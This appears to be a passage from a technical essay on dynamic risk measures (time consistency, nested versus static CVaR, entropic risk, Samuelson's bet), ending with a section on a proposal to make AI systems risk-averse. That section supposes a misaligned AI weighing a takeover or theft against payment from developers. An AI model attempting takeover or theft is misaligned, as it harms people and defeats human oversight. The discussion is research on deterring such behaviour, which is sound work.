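The axiom concerns how an agent ranks prospects. A separate question is whether a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. Shapiro, in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, proposes a principle for this: an optimal decision at a node should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Minimising static CVaR violates it. CVaR also has the form

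$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(Z) = \min_r \left\{ r + \tfrac{1}{a}\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-r,0)] \right\},$$

and the best threshold $r$ depends on every branch of the tree. An agent that fixes $r$ at the start and uses it later is still responding to branches it has left behind. The same problem arises if the agent minimises the sum of the CVaRs of the individual steps, all measured from the start, because each has its own threshold. Minimising a valid bound on the CVaR of the whole run therefore does not guarantee consistent decisions within it.

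Consistent preferences don't guarantee a consistent policy either. In an example from Shapiro and Pichler, the agent minimises the worst-case cost, which is a time-consistent objective. The first step leads to a mild or a severe state. The agent then chooses a number $x$ between 1 and 2, and the cost is $x$ in the mild state or $4x$ in the severe one. The lowest possible worst-case cost is 4, which requires $x = 1$ in the severe state. In the mild state, any allowed $x$ leaves the worst case at 4. So a policy that chooses 2 in the mild state is optimal from the start, although an agent that reached that state would choose 1.

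Strict monotonicity removes this slack. A measure is strictly monotone if the risk always rises when costs rise in some outcomes of positive probability and fall in none. Any waste then raises the risk, and Shapiro and Pichler prove that every optimal policy is consistent if the one-step measures are strictly monotone. Without this property, an optimal policy is still consistent if it is unique, and under mild conditions at least one optimal policy is consistent. CVaR isn't strictly monotone at tail levels below 1 because it ignores changes outside the tail, and neither is nested CVaR. Adding the expected cost to the measure with any positive weight makes it strictly monotone. Solving the problem backwards also avoids the waste, since it optimises the action at every node. But an agent that learns only from its nested CVaR at the start of a run can act wastefully in the milder branches, even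 though its objective is time-consistent.

### Later measures chosen to fit the policy

Whether a policy counts as time-consistent depends on the measures used to assess it later, and whoever sets up the problem chooses them. Shapiro and Pichler conclude that adjusting the later preferences can make any problem time-consistent. In their example, the planner first minimises static CVaR over the whole task, keeps the optimal threshold $r$, and from then on minimises the expected excess over $r$. The policy counts as time-consistent because expectations are time-consistent, even though $r$ still depends on branches that can no longer occur.

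Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, start instead from a given policy. Using a law-invariant risk measure, they construct new one-step measures that make this policy optimal at every later state. For each alternative policy, they keep only the next states in which its cost is at least as high as the given policy's. To evaluate a cost, they subtract the given policy's cost, measure the risk of the difference on those states, and take the largest result over all alternatives. The given policy always scores 0, and no alternative can score less. Shapiro and Li note that the new measures depend on the policy and are not law invariant.

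They say the construction can be used whenever no other policy is uniformly better, but their formal condition compares costs only one step at a time. Suppose one action costs 0 and leads to an unavoidable cost of 100, while another costs 1 and leads to no further cost. The policy that takes the first action meets the condition, because its first step costs less and every policy incurs the 100 in the state that follows. The constructed measures subtract the policy's own cost in each state, so they assign the certain cost of 100 a risk of 0 and make this policy optimal, even though the alternative costs only 1.

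Calling a policy time-consistent therefore means little until someone fixes the later risk measures on independent grounds. The axiom for preferences is more meaningful because it applies to measures that the developer fixes in advance and uses for every plan. In the gamble, the agent's rankings conflicted even though it used the same two models on both days.

### The case for weaker consistency

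Some finance researchers want to exclude reversals like the one from 48 to 60 without requiring nested risk. In *Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures*, Roorda and Schumacher (2005) distinguish three notions of consistency. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, in terms of costs. A cost is acceptable here if its risk is at most 0.

| Notion | Requirement | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
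| Conditional | A cost is acceptable in a state tomorrow exactly when the same cost, set to 0 in all other states, is acceptable today | Meets it |
| Sequential | Today's risk lies between the lowest and highest risk tomorrow | Fails, since 48 is below 60 |
| Strong (the axiom above) | A ranking that holds in every state tomorrow holds today | Fails |

Static CVaR also fails the sequential test. In the earlier example from Artzner and colleagues, it was 9 in both states tomorrow but 9.375 today. It passes for plans A and B, because its values of 3 and 2.5 both lie in the permitted range from 2 to 3. Only strong consistency requires those values to be equal. In *How to apply Tail Value at Risk over multiple time steps*, Roorda and Schumacher (2008) compare nested CVaR with a version modified to satisfy the sequential condition, and prefer the modified version when low tail levels matter.

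The main argument in *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures* (Roorda and Schumacher, 2012) concerns what the risk figure is for. If it is a price at which the owner can sell, replacing tomorrow's position with tomorrow's price makes no difference. If it is a reserve held in case things go badly, it does. Needing a reserve of 60 in some state isn't the same as losing 60 there, and nesting amounts to holding a reserve against the need for a reserve. In *Weakly Time Consistent Concave Valuations and their Dual Representations*, Roorda and Schumacher (2015) give the example of a rule that covers the worst 0.5% of cases each year. Over two years it becomes a "TVaR of TVaR" (TVaR is another name for CVaR), which they consider overly conservative. A limit on an agent's plan is more like a reserve than a price, since the agent usually can't pay someone the risk figure to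 take over the rest of the task.

The loss from paid swaps also depends on how the agent values a trade. The agent in the example compared everything it would hold before and after each swap. Roorda and Schumacher (2012) consider a market that values each trade separately, with different prices for buying and selling. If the agent valued trades this way, it would still accept the first swap but refuse the second. In the second swap, it would take on 50 plus a fee of 5 and get rid of the gamble. A cautious valuation counts only the gamble's lowest expected cost, 40, as the saving, so the trade has a risk of 15. Roorda and Schumacher prove that two conditions are enough to rule out sure losses in such a market. Whatever is acceptable in every state tomorrow must be acceptable today, and a position that can lose but never gain must always be unacceptable. The risk measure in the example meets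 both conditions. Strong consistency is necessary only if buying and selling prices coincide.

This defence suits a dealer better than an agent deciding what to do next. An agent that chooses between two repairs compares whole plans and doesn't treat switching between them as a separate contract. It can lose even when its risk figures stay within the sequential limits. If it holds plan A, it will pay 0.4 for plan B, because static CVaR falls from 3 to 2.5. Tomorrow it will rate the two plans equally in either state, so it will switch back to plan A if offered 0.01. It ends up with plan A again and is 0.39 worse off.

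Weaker consistency also takes more computation, because one figure per node is no longer enough. The 2015 paper uses several, for a range of levels of risk aversion. Still, even the weaker notion of conditional consistency allows at most one way of updating a given measure, under the mild condition that the measure responds to every possible loss. For a coherent measure, the update conditions each distribution in the set on what has happened.

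Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that an agent should look only at what may still happen. He argues that risks the agent has already borne still matter even if nothing came of them, so its later preferences should be its original ones, conditioned on those risks. After an up move, the agent would still count the branch it didn't enter. If it swapped the gamble for the sure cost of 50 only after an up move, the risk of the whole prospect as seen from the start would rise from 48 to 54, so it keeps the gamble and never pays the second fee. An agent that minimises static CVaR can keep to its original plan in the same way.

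Shapiro's principle rules out such an agent, but anyone who accepts Machina's argument will reject the principle. The practical objections are stronger. To check an action, an overseer would need a record of every risk the agent had faced, including those that did not materialize, because two agents in the same situation could have good reason to act differently. Someone must also decide where the record begins. If a new copy of the agent takes over after the first move without the record, it will assess the gamble at 60 and pay to get rid of it.

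## When nested risk is higher than static risk and when it is lower

The common belief that nesting compounds caution is well founded when small costs accumulate at every step. But when the cost comes from a single catastrophe that ends the run, nested CVaR can be lower than static CVaR at the same tail level.

### Two tasks of 100 steps

In the first task, every step adds an independent cost drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The CVaR of one such cost at tail level $a$ is $\varphi(z)/a$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $z$ is the value that the cost exceeds with probability $a$. At a tail level of 5%, $z$ is 1.645 and CVaR is 2.06.

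The variances of independent costs add, so the total cost of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10 and a static CVaR of 20.6. The nested calculation starts at the last step, where the risk is 2.06 whatever happened before. Because this risk is constant, translation invariance lets us add it unchanged to the risk of the step before, which is also 2.06. Repeating this back to the first step gives a nested CVaR of 206. Static risk therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ here, while nested risk grows in proportion to $T$.

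A total cost of 206 is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in $10^{94}$. Good and bad steps mostly cancel out in the total, which keeps static risk low. Nested risk does not reflect this cancellation because it adds up the average of the worst 5% at every step.

In the second task, each step has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 1 and ends the run. There are no other losses. The chance of a catastrophe within 100 steps is $P = 1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. Static CVaR at 5% is $\min(1, P/0.05)$, which is 1 because the worst 5% of runs all end in catastrophe.

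For nested CVaR, let $v_k$ be the risk with $k$ steps left. The worst 5% of cases at a node consist of the 0.1% in which the catastrophe happens now and another 4.9% in which the run continues with a risk of $v_{k-1}$. Therefore

$$v_k = \frac{0.001 \times 1 + 0.049\,v_{k-1}}{0.05} = 0.02 + 0.98\,v_{k-1}.$$

Since $v_0 = 0$, this gives $v_k = 1-0.98^k$. With 100 steps left, nested CVaR is 0.87, below the static value of 1.

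| Steps | Normal costs, static | Normal costs, nested | Catastrophe, static | Catastrophe, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 20.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 52 | 14.9 | 107 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 20.6 | 206 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 46.1 | 1,031 | 1 | over 0.999 |

The dual form explains why the order reverses. At a level of 5%, the static opponent can make any complete run at most 20 times as likely, while the nested opponent can use that factor at every node. With normal costs, every step has bad branches, so these factors multiply along a run in which many steps go badly. But a catastrophe happens only once in a run, so the nested opponent can use the factor on it only once. Raising the chance of catastrophe at every step from 0.1% to 2% also makes the run less likely to reach later steps, so a catastrophe at the first step becomes 20 times as likely, but one at step 100 only 3 times as likely.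 The static opponent can make catastrophes at all steps 10.5 times as likely, which is enough to make a catastrophe certain.

In this kind of task, nested CVaR is at least 63% of static CVaR if the chance of catastrophe per step is a constant $d$ no larger than the tail level $a$. This is because static CVaR is at most $dT/a$ and at most 1, while nested CVaR is at least $1-e^{-dT/a}$. Still, a limit of 0.7 on nested CVaR would allow the 52-step task, although its static CVaR is 1.

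The way a developer divides a task into steps also affects nested CVaR differently in the two tasks. If each step of the first task is counted as four smaller ones, each with a quarter of the variance, static CVaR stays at 20.6 but nested CVaR doubles to 413. Assessing the task in blocks of ten original steps instead reduces nested CVaR to 65. In the second task, splitting each step into four, each with a 0.025% chance of catastrophe, barely changes nested CVaR, from 0.867 to 0.865.

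A developer who finds 206 too high might choose a milder tail level for each step. At a level of about 89%, the nested CVaR of the normal costs matches their static CVaR of 20.6, but the nested CVaR of the catastrophe is only 0.106, about a tenth of its static CVaR. No single per-step level makes nested and static CVaR agree on both tasks, so correcting for routine variation can leave an agent nearly indifferent to a rare disaster.

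### An example with sixteen outcomes

Huang, Iancu and colleagues (2011) made the general comparison in *The Price of Dynamic Inconsistency for Distortion Risk Measures*, which Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian later expanded into *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*. Because a static measure is easier to specify than a risk measure for every node, they asked which nested measures come closest to a given static one and how much the two can differ.

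They refute the belief that nesting always raises CVaR with a tree of two steps, where each node has four equally likely branches. The tail level is 3/4. In a simple version of the example, every outcome costs either 1 or 0:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Plan Y | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

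Static CVaR discards the best 4 of the 16 outcomes and averages the other 12. Plan X has exactly four outcomes that cost 0, so its static CVaR is 1. Plan Y has only nine outcomes that cost 1, which gives $9/12 = 0.75$.

Nested CVaR discards the best quarter of the outcomes at each node, and then the best quarter of the nodes. In plan X, nodes 3 and 4 each have two outcomes with cost 0, but the calculation discards only one of the two at each node, which leaves each node with a risk of 2/3. Every outcome at nodes 1 and 2 has cost 1, so the risk at those nodes is 1. At the root, the calculation discards one of the two better nodes and averages 1, 1 and 2/3, which gives 0.89. In plan Y, each of the first three nodes has one good outcome, which the calculation discards. Every outcome at node 4 is good, so the calculation discards that node at the root. All the remaining outcomes have cost 1,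 so the nested risk is 1.

Nested CVaR therefore averages a smaller share of the outcomes, $(3/4)^2$ or 9/16 instead of 3/4, but those outcomes can't be picked freely from the whole tree. The smaller share makes nested risk higher than static risk for plan Y, and the restriction on which outcomes are averaged makes it lower for plan X.

If a good outcome in the original example brings a gain of $M$ instead of a cost of 0, the static CVaR of plan X is still 1, but its nested CVaR is $(8-M)/9$, which is negative when $M$ exceeds 8. The 63% floor for a single catastrophe does not apply to tasks like this, where a large enough gain can push nested CVaR arbitrarily far below static CVaR. If an agent's reward for success is counted as a negative cost, a plan can therefore meet a nested limit but exceed a static one.

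### The product rule

Suppose step $t$ uses CVaR at level $a_t$. Huang and colleagues show that the resulting nested CVaR never exceeds static CVaR at level $a$, whatever the costs, exactly when

$$a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_T \ge a.$$

The "if" part follows from the dual form. The nested opponent can multiply the probability of a branch at step $t$ by at most $1/a_t$, and so the probability of a complete run by at most $1/(a_1 \cdots a_T)$. If this bound is no more than $1/a$, the static opponent can choose the same distribution, so static risk is at least as high. Similarly, a quantilizer that chooses separately at each step multiplies the probability of each action by at most $1/q$, and so the probability of a complete run by at most $1/q^T$.

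The "only if" part follows from an example in which a cost of 1 arises only if an independent event of probability $a_t$ happens at every step. The opponent can make each event certain when its turn comes, so nested CVaR is 1. If the product of the levels is below $a$, static CVaR is that product divided by $a$, which is less than 1. The example requires branches with probabilities as low as the tail levels. In a tree of fair coin flips, CVaR at level 0.5 already equals the worst case at each step, so any lower level gives the same result and the rule applies with 0.5 in its place.

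When the product of the levels is below $a$, nested CVaR is higher than static CVaR for some costs, but not necessarily for the task at hand. In the catastrophe task, the product is $0.05^{100}$, and nested CVaR is still lower.

The rule also limits the overstatement. For costs that are never negative, nested CVaR is at most

$$\frac{a}{a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_T}$$

times static CVaR, or at most equal to it if this ratio is below 1. The restriction on the costs is necessary because subtracting a constant from every cost could bring static CVaR close to zero and make the ratio as large as one likes. If the costs have a known minimum, measuring them from that minimum solves the problem.

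With ten steps at 5%, the ratio of nested CVaR to static CVaR at 5% can reach $0.05/0.05^{10} = 20^9$, or 512 billion. This happens if an agent tests ten independent safeguards one after another, each with a 5% chance of failing, and harm occurs only when all ten fail. The chance of harm is about 1 in 10 trillion, and static CVaR is about two trillionths of the cost. Nested CVaR is the full cost, as if the harm were certain. The extra safeguards don't reduce it, because at every node the failure of the next safeguard makes up the entire worst 5% of outcomes.

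The same nested measure overstates the risk of a harm that requires every step to fail, such as one a developer guards against with layers of safeguards. It understates the risk of a harm that any one step can cause, such as when an agent works for a long time near something fragile.

In most tasks, the ratio of nested to static risk is far below its maximum. A rule that covers the worst 0.5% of cases each year, the case that Roorda and Schumacher criticise, can in principle be as strict over two years as a static level of $0.005^2$, or 1 in 40,000. That would multiply the risk figure by up to 200, but reaching 200 requires a loss that depends on two rare events in a row. If the losses in the two years are independent and normal with mean zero, nested CVaR is only $\sqrt{2}$ times static CVaR, or 41% higher.

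### Nested measures that are never too low

To guarantee a static limit with a stepwise calculation, an overseer needs a nested measure that is at least as high as static CVaR for every possible cost. Taking the highest CVaR among all nodes after the first step is not enough, as the earlier example with states u and d showed.

Huang and colleagues prove that reversing the order does work. If the calculation takes the worst case after the first step and then applies CVaR to the first step, the result is never below static CVaR. The same holds for every distortion risk measure, including CVaR. A distortion risk measure is a coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the cost and gives no credit for diversification between costs that rise and fall together. The calculation must therefore apply a stricter measure to later steps than to the first.

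Making the static set of distributions rectangular gives the tightest bound of this kind. As in the earlier gamble, the opponent may then choose separately at each node. Here it can choose any branch probabilities that the original distributions allow at that node. Robust planning often gives its imagined opponent the same freedom. The enlarged set contains the original one, so the new measure is never lower than the static one. It is also the lowest time-consistent coherent measure with this property.

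For static CVaR at level $a$, the new measure turns out to be a nested CVaR whose level depends on the probability $p$ of reaching the node, as judged from the start:

$$\text{level at the node} = \begin{cases} \text{worst case}, & p \le 1-a \\[4pt] \dfrac{p-1+a}{p}, & p > 1-a. \end{cases}$$

With $a$ at 5%, every node that the agent reaches with a probability of 95% or less gets a worst-case evaluation. For example, if a node has a probability of 90%, the rest of the tree has a probability of 10%. The static opponent can multiply that 10% by up to 20, so it can move almost all the probability there. It can then put the tiny probability left on the node entirely on the worst branch, which makes that branch certain if the agent reaches the node. With this choice, the static opponent can barely change the total through the node, but the rectangular set lets the opponent combine it with a different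 choice elsewhere that makes the node likely.

If a node's probability $p$ is above 95%, the rest of the tree has too little probability for the opponent to move the entire distribution there. Some of it must stay on the node, which limits how far the opponent can concentrate it on one branch. The level is the original 5% at the root, 4.0% at a node with a probability of 99%, and 1.0% at one with a probability of 96%.

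The bound is exact for the catastrophe. In a version with 50 steps, static CVaR is 0.98, while nested CVaR with a constant level of 5% is only 0.64. After $t$ safe steps, the agent is at a node with probability $0.999^t$, so the level falls from 5% at the first step to 0.23% at the last. Working backwards with these levels gives 0.98, the same as static CVaR. In the 100-step version, the probability of the node falls below 95% after 52 safe steps. The risk there is the worst case, 1, so every earlier node also has a risk of 1, matching the static figure. A stepwise calculation can therefore capture the whole risk of a catastrophe, but only if it becomes stricter the longer the run stays safe. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that financial regulators would need increasingly conservative measures at later stages to be sure of covering a static CVaR.

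The bound is much less useful for a task that branches a lot. With normally distributed costs, each particular result of the first step has a probability of zero, so the calculation uses the worst case from there on. The bound is then infinite because a normally distributed cost has no maximum. An agent repairing software has a milder version of this problem. If the first command can return three different outputs and none has a probability above 95%, every later evaluation uses the worst case.

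The overseer must also know $p$, the probability at the start of reaching the current node. A stepwise test cannot compute $p$ from the current state alone.

### Nested measures that are never too high

By the product rule, nested risk is a lower bound on static risk whenever the product of its levels is at least $a$. For two steps and a low tail level, Huang and colleagues find that the best choice is $\sqrt{a}$ at both steps, which is 22.4% when $a$ is 5%. This choice balances the errors for two kinds of cost. In the first kind, the bad outcomes are concentrated under a single first-step node, and the bound misses much of the risk if the first level is too mild. In the second, they are spread over several nodes, and the bound misses much of the risk if the second level is too mild. Since the product of the levels can't go below $a$, equal levels give the smallest worst-case error.

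This holds on a tree with $N$ equally likely branches at each node if $a$ is at most $1/N$. When $a$ is higher, which means less caution overall, the best lower bound is stricter at the second step than at the first.

The table compares several nested measures with static CVaR at 5%, for a two-step tree with ten equally likely branches at each node and no negative costs. Static CVaR is then the average of the worst 5 of 100 outcomes.

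| Nested measure | Compared with static CVaR | Largest possible ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 22.4% at both steps | Never higher | 2.24 |
| CVaR at 5% at one step, expected cost at the other | Never higher | 10 |
| Worst case at both steps (the rectangular bound) | Never lower | 5 |

The ratio for the best lower bound is $N\sqrt{a}$, and the ratio for the best upper bound is its square, $N^2a$. Huang and colleagues report that, for two steps, the best lower bound has the smaller ratio for any number of branches and any tail level. A lower bound can divide the caution between the steps to suit both kinds of cost. This isn't possible for an upper bound, because it must use the worst case at any node with a probability of $1-a$ or less.

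These ratios are for the least favourable cost, and the ranking can reverse for a particular plan. In the sixteen-outcome example, CVaR at the first step followed by the worst case gives 1 for both plans. Using $\sqrt{3/4}$ at both steps gives 0.82 for plan X and 0.75 for plan Y. The upper bound is therefore exact for plan X and the lower bound for plan Y.

Lower bounds are also harder to assess over many steps. Multiplying the levels is enough to find how far a nested CVaR can exceed a static one. Finding how far it can fall short requires calculating, for each distribution available to the static opponent, how much the nested opponent's set would have to grow to include it. This calculation involves groups of branches at every node, and the result at each node depends on the results at all the nodes below it. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues takes on the order of $N^{T^2}$ operations.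 With $N = 2$ branches per node and $T = 10$ steps, the tree has only 1,024 leaves, but $N^{T^2}$ is about $10^{30}$. For distortion risk measures in general, finding the exact ratio is NP-hard even with a single step, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

The advantage over two steps is a poor guide to a task with 100 steps. To keep the product at 5% with equal levels, each step must use CVaR at 97%, which is close to the expected cost. Nested CVaR is then 6.9 for the normal costs, a third of the static figure. For the catastrophe it is 0.098, barely above the expected cost of 0.095. Using a level of 5% at the first step and the expected cost afterwards raises the catastrophe's nested CVaR to 0.112. This is the highest value that fixed levels with a product of at least 5% can give, but static CVaR is 1.

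## Caution built into a utility function

No fixed CVaR tail level makes the stepwise and static calculations agree on every task. They do agree for an agent that maximises the expected value of a certain kind of utility function. The argument for this starts with a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered over lunch.

### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take 100 such bets. The mean gain from 100 bets is $5,000, with a standard deviation of $1,500, and 34 wins are enough to come out ahead. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) puts the chance of losing any money at about 1 in 2,300 and the chance of losing more than $1,000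 at 1 in 62,000.

An agent that accepts a bet only if its CVaR at 5% is below zero behaves much like the colleague. In the worst 5% of cases for one bet, the agent loses $100, so the CVaR is 100 and the agent refuses. With 100 bets together, the agent gains about $1,900 on average in the worst 5% of cases, so it accepts them under static CVaR. It refuses them under nested CVaR, because each bet adds 100 and the total of 10,000 equals the loss from losing every toss.

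The static agent also changes its mind partway through. After 99 bets, the earlier results are fixed amounts and the last bet has a CVaR of 100 on its own, so the agent refuses it. It would prefer to stop even earlier, once fewer than about 40 bets remain. If it can stop at any time and foresees this, it won't start. It knows it will refuse the last bet, so the 99th becomes the last one it could take, and it refuses that for the same reason, and so on back to the first. It accepts the series only if it can commit to all 100 bets, as Samuelson assumed his colleague would.

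Samuelson proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can't combine these answers if it would refuse the single bet at every wealth level it might reach during the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, the last one lowers expected utility, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same argument, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one, which is worse than none. For this kind of agent, refusing each bet therefore means refusing the whole series. Similarly, an agent that would accept the bet at every wealth level must accept the series.

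Samuelson thought the colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. Its owners become safer only if more of them share that loss. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which together have a mean gain of $50 and a standard deviation of $15. Similarly, an agent reduces its risk by spreading a fixed exposure over many independent steps, but not by taking more steps of the same size.

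### Rabin's calibration argument

It is a strong assumption that the agent would refuse the bet at every wealth level. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, a common choice in economics, refuses Samuelson's bet only if it has less than $200. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who would refuse one toss now may still find a long series worth taking if single tosses become acceptable at higher wealth.

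Rabin argues that the premise is absurd as a description of people. Suppose someone with diminishing marginal utility refuses an even bet of losing $10 or gaining $11. The next $11 are worth no more to them than the last $10, so on average each dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. If they refuse the bet at every wealth level, the value of a dollar falls by at least this factor with every further $11. A dollar is worth at most 3/20 as much after gaining $220, and at most 1/2,000 as much after gaining $880. Such a person would refuse an even bet of losing $100 or gaining any sum, however large.

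Always refusing Samuelson's bet has similar consequences, although the value of a dollar need not fall as fast. The next $200 are worth no more than the last $100 the colleague already has, and each further $200 is worth at most half as much as the $200 before. All possible gains together are therefore worth less than twice that last $100. The colleague should then also refuse any even bet that risks $200, whatever the prize. Rabin calculates that the colleague would have to value a dollar about $8 \times 10^{20}$ times as much when $10,000 poorer.

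Samuelson blamed the colleague's answer on treating small probabilities as if they were zero. Rabin replies that a 1 in 2,300 chance of a modest loss is negligible, and that people refuse small bets because they dislike losses relative to what they have now and judge each bet in isolation. This is a strong objection to expected utility as an account of how people treat small risks, but it does not refute Samuelson's theorem. The developer of an artificial agent can also choose a utility function that satisfies the theorem's premise, if the function's other consequences are tolerable.

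### The entropic risk measure

One family of utility functions satisfies the premise automatically. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) treats a given gamble in the same way however rich it is, so if it refuses a bet once, it refuses it at every wealth level. The corresponding risk measure is the entropic risk measure:

$$\rho_\gamma(Z) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma Z}\big].$$

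The parameter $\gamma > 0$ sets how cautious the agent is. Entropic risk approaches the expected cost as $\gamma$ approaches 0 and the worst case as $\gamma$ grows without limit. The agent refuses Samuelson's bet if $\gamma$ is above about 0.0048 per dollar. At $\gamma = 0.01$, one bet has a risk of 35.5 and 100 bets have a risk of 3,554, so the agent refuses both. At $\gamma = 0.001$, the risks are −38.8 and −3,879, so it accepts both.

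To see that nested and static entropic risk are equal, let $\mathbb{E}_t$ be the expectation given what the agent knows after $t$ steps. By definition, $e^{\gamma\rho_{t+1}(Z)} = \mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{\gamma Z}]$. Therefore

$$\rho_t(\rho_{t+1}(Z)) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{\gamma Z}]\big] = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}_t[e^{\gamma Z}] = \rho_t(Z).$$

This gives stepwise limits a guarantee that they lack under CVaR. If the next step's entropic risk is at most $r$ after every history, the entropic risk of the whole run, measured once at the start, is at most $Tr$. It also limits the chance of a large total cost, because Markov's inequality gives

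$$P(Z \ge z) \le e^{-\gamma(z - Tr)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.1 on each of 100 steps, the chance of a total cost of 100 or more is at most $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,000.

As with a cap on the chance of harm, the limit must hold after every history. Suppose the credentials have the earlier 0.1% chance of being misconfigured, and each of 100 steps causes a loss of 1 if they are. At $\gamma = 1$, each step's risk measured from the start is only 0.0017. These risks sum to 0.17, but the risk of the total loss is 93. If the first leak is visible, a test that uses the history will assign the second step a risk of 1 and can stop the run there.

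The caution parameter $\gamma$ must also stay constant throughout the run. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies what happens when it changes. Nested risk can be lower than static risk at the initial $\gamma$ if $\gamma$ falls during the run, and is at least as high if $\gamma$ rises.

Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, which left only the expectation and the worst case among coherent measures, also applies more generally. It implies that a risk measure must be entropic if it is time-consistent, gives a positive risk to every possible loss, and depends at the start only on the distribution of the total cost. The expected cost and the worst case count here as limiting members of the entropic family. The original proof used an infinite horizon. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that the result already holds with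 two periods, provided that each period brings enough new randomness.

Beiglböck and colleagues regard the requirement that risk depend only on the distribution of final costs as strong, because it ignores when the agent learns the outcome. A loss decided at the first step must have the same risk as an equally likely loss decided at the second. If a measure may treat them differently, many other time-consistent measures are possible, including nested CVaR. A developer who wants both time consistency and dependence only on the distribution of final costs must use an entropic measure.

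Additivity over independent gambles is a slightly weaker requirement. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) show in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that, for bounded gambles, the monotone measures with this property are exactly the weighted averages of entropic measures with different parameters, including negative parameters and the limiting cases. Under an average of two cautious entropic measures, the value of 100 independent bets taken together therefore equals the sum of their separate values, but the average can still be time-inconsistent when later bets depend on earlier results.

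### The price of constant risk aversion

A single parameter, $\gamma$, sets the caution for both small and large costs. For normally distributed costs with mean zero, entropic risk is $\gamma/2$ times the variance. In the earlier task of 100 independent steps with a standard deviation of 1, $\gamma = 4.1$ gives each step a risk of 2.06, matching its CVaR at 5%, but gives the whole task a risk of 206. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.41 gives the task a risk of 20.6, matching its static CVaR, but gives each step a risk of only 0.21. Under entropic risk, the stepwise and total figures agree, but the developer can't choose them separately.

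Large losses dominate entropic risk. If a catastrophe causes a loss of $C$ with probability $p$, and $\gamma C$ is large enough, its entropic risk is close to $C - \ln(1/p)/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a 2% chance of losing 1,000 has a risk of 961. Making the loss 100 times less likely lowers this only to 915, while CVaR at 5% falls from 400 to 4. An agent using this measure may therefore place little value on precautions that make a disaster much rarer but still possible. Mu and colleagues note that entropic risk is infinite for some thick-tailed losses, even though their mean and variance are finite.

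### Risk-averse AIs

Rabin mentions an example from Hansson of how extreme CARA preferences can be. Someone who is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing will also prefer the sure $7 to any prize, however large, that has less than about a 40% chance. Thornley and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), want AI systems to have this kind of preference. They propose training them to approximate the utility function

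$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the system's total wealth, including the present value of future payments. If losses of wealth count as costs, maximising this expected utility is the same as minimising entropic risk with $\gamma = \alpha$.

The purpose is to make a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, prefer payment to rebellion. Suppose it thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cares about resources in proportion to their amount, developers would have to offer it more than half of everything it could seize. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, the utility of a takeover can't exceed 0.5. An offer of $x$ dollars that the AI expects to receive with probability 51% is better if

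$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which requires about $394. At a 10% annual discount rate, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

Too much risk aversion can make an AI less safe. If $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.07, the AI would rather attempt a theft of $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with $\alpha$ of one millionth is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and buying its cooperation would cost $3.94 million. Thornley and MacAskill think developers could afford offers across much of this range, which leaves considerable room for error in training.

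A quantilizer limits how far an agent may depart from a base policy, whereas this proposal changes which gambles the agent prefers. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, the authors add that their form of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

The proposal doesn't work on an AI that is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to use less powerful systems to help align their successors. Some readers objected that deterring weak rebellions would remove useful warnings. Thornley and MacAskill replied that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide similar evidence without the damage.

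Training is a more serious difficulty, because developers can only offer small gambles but need the caution to extend to control of the world. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in which it extended substantially but imperfectly. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a sceptic was told only that the chance of success with superintelligent systems is high enough to justify trying. Rabin's work gives a reason for doubt. An agent that maximises the expected utility of its total wealth and refuses small bets must also refuse huge ones, but people refuse small bets without refusing huge ones, and an AI could learn to do the same.

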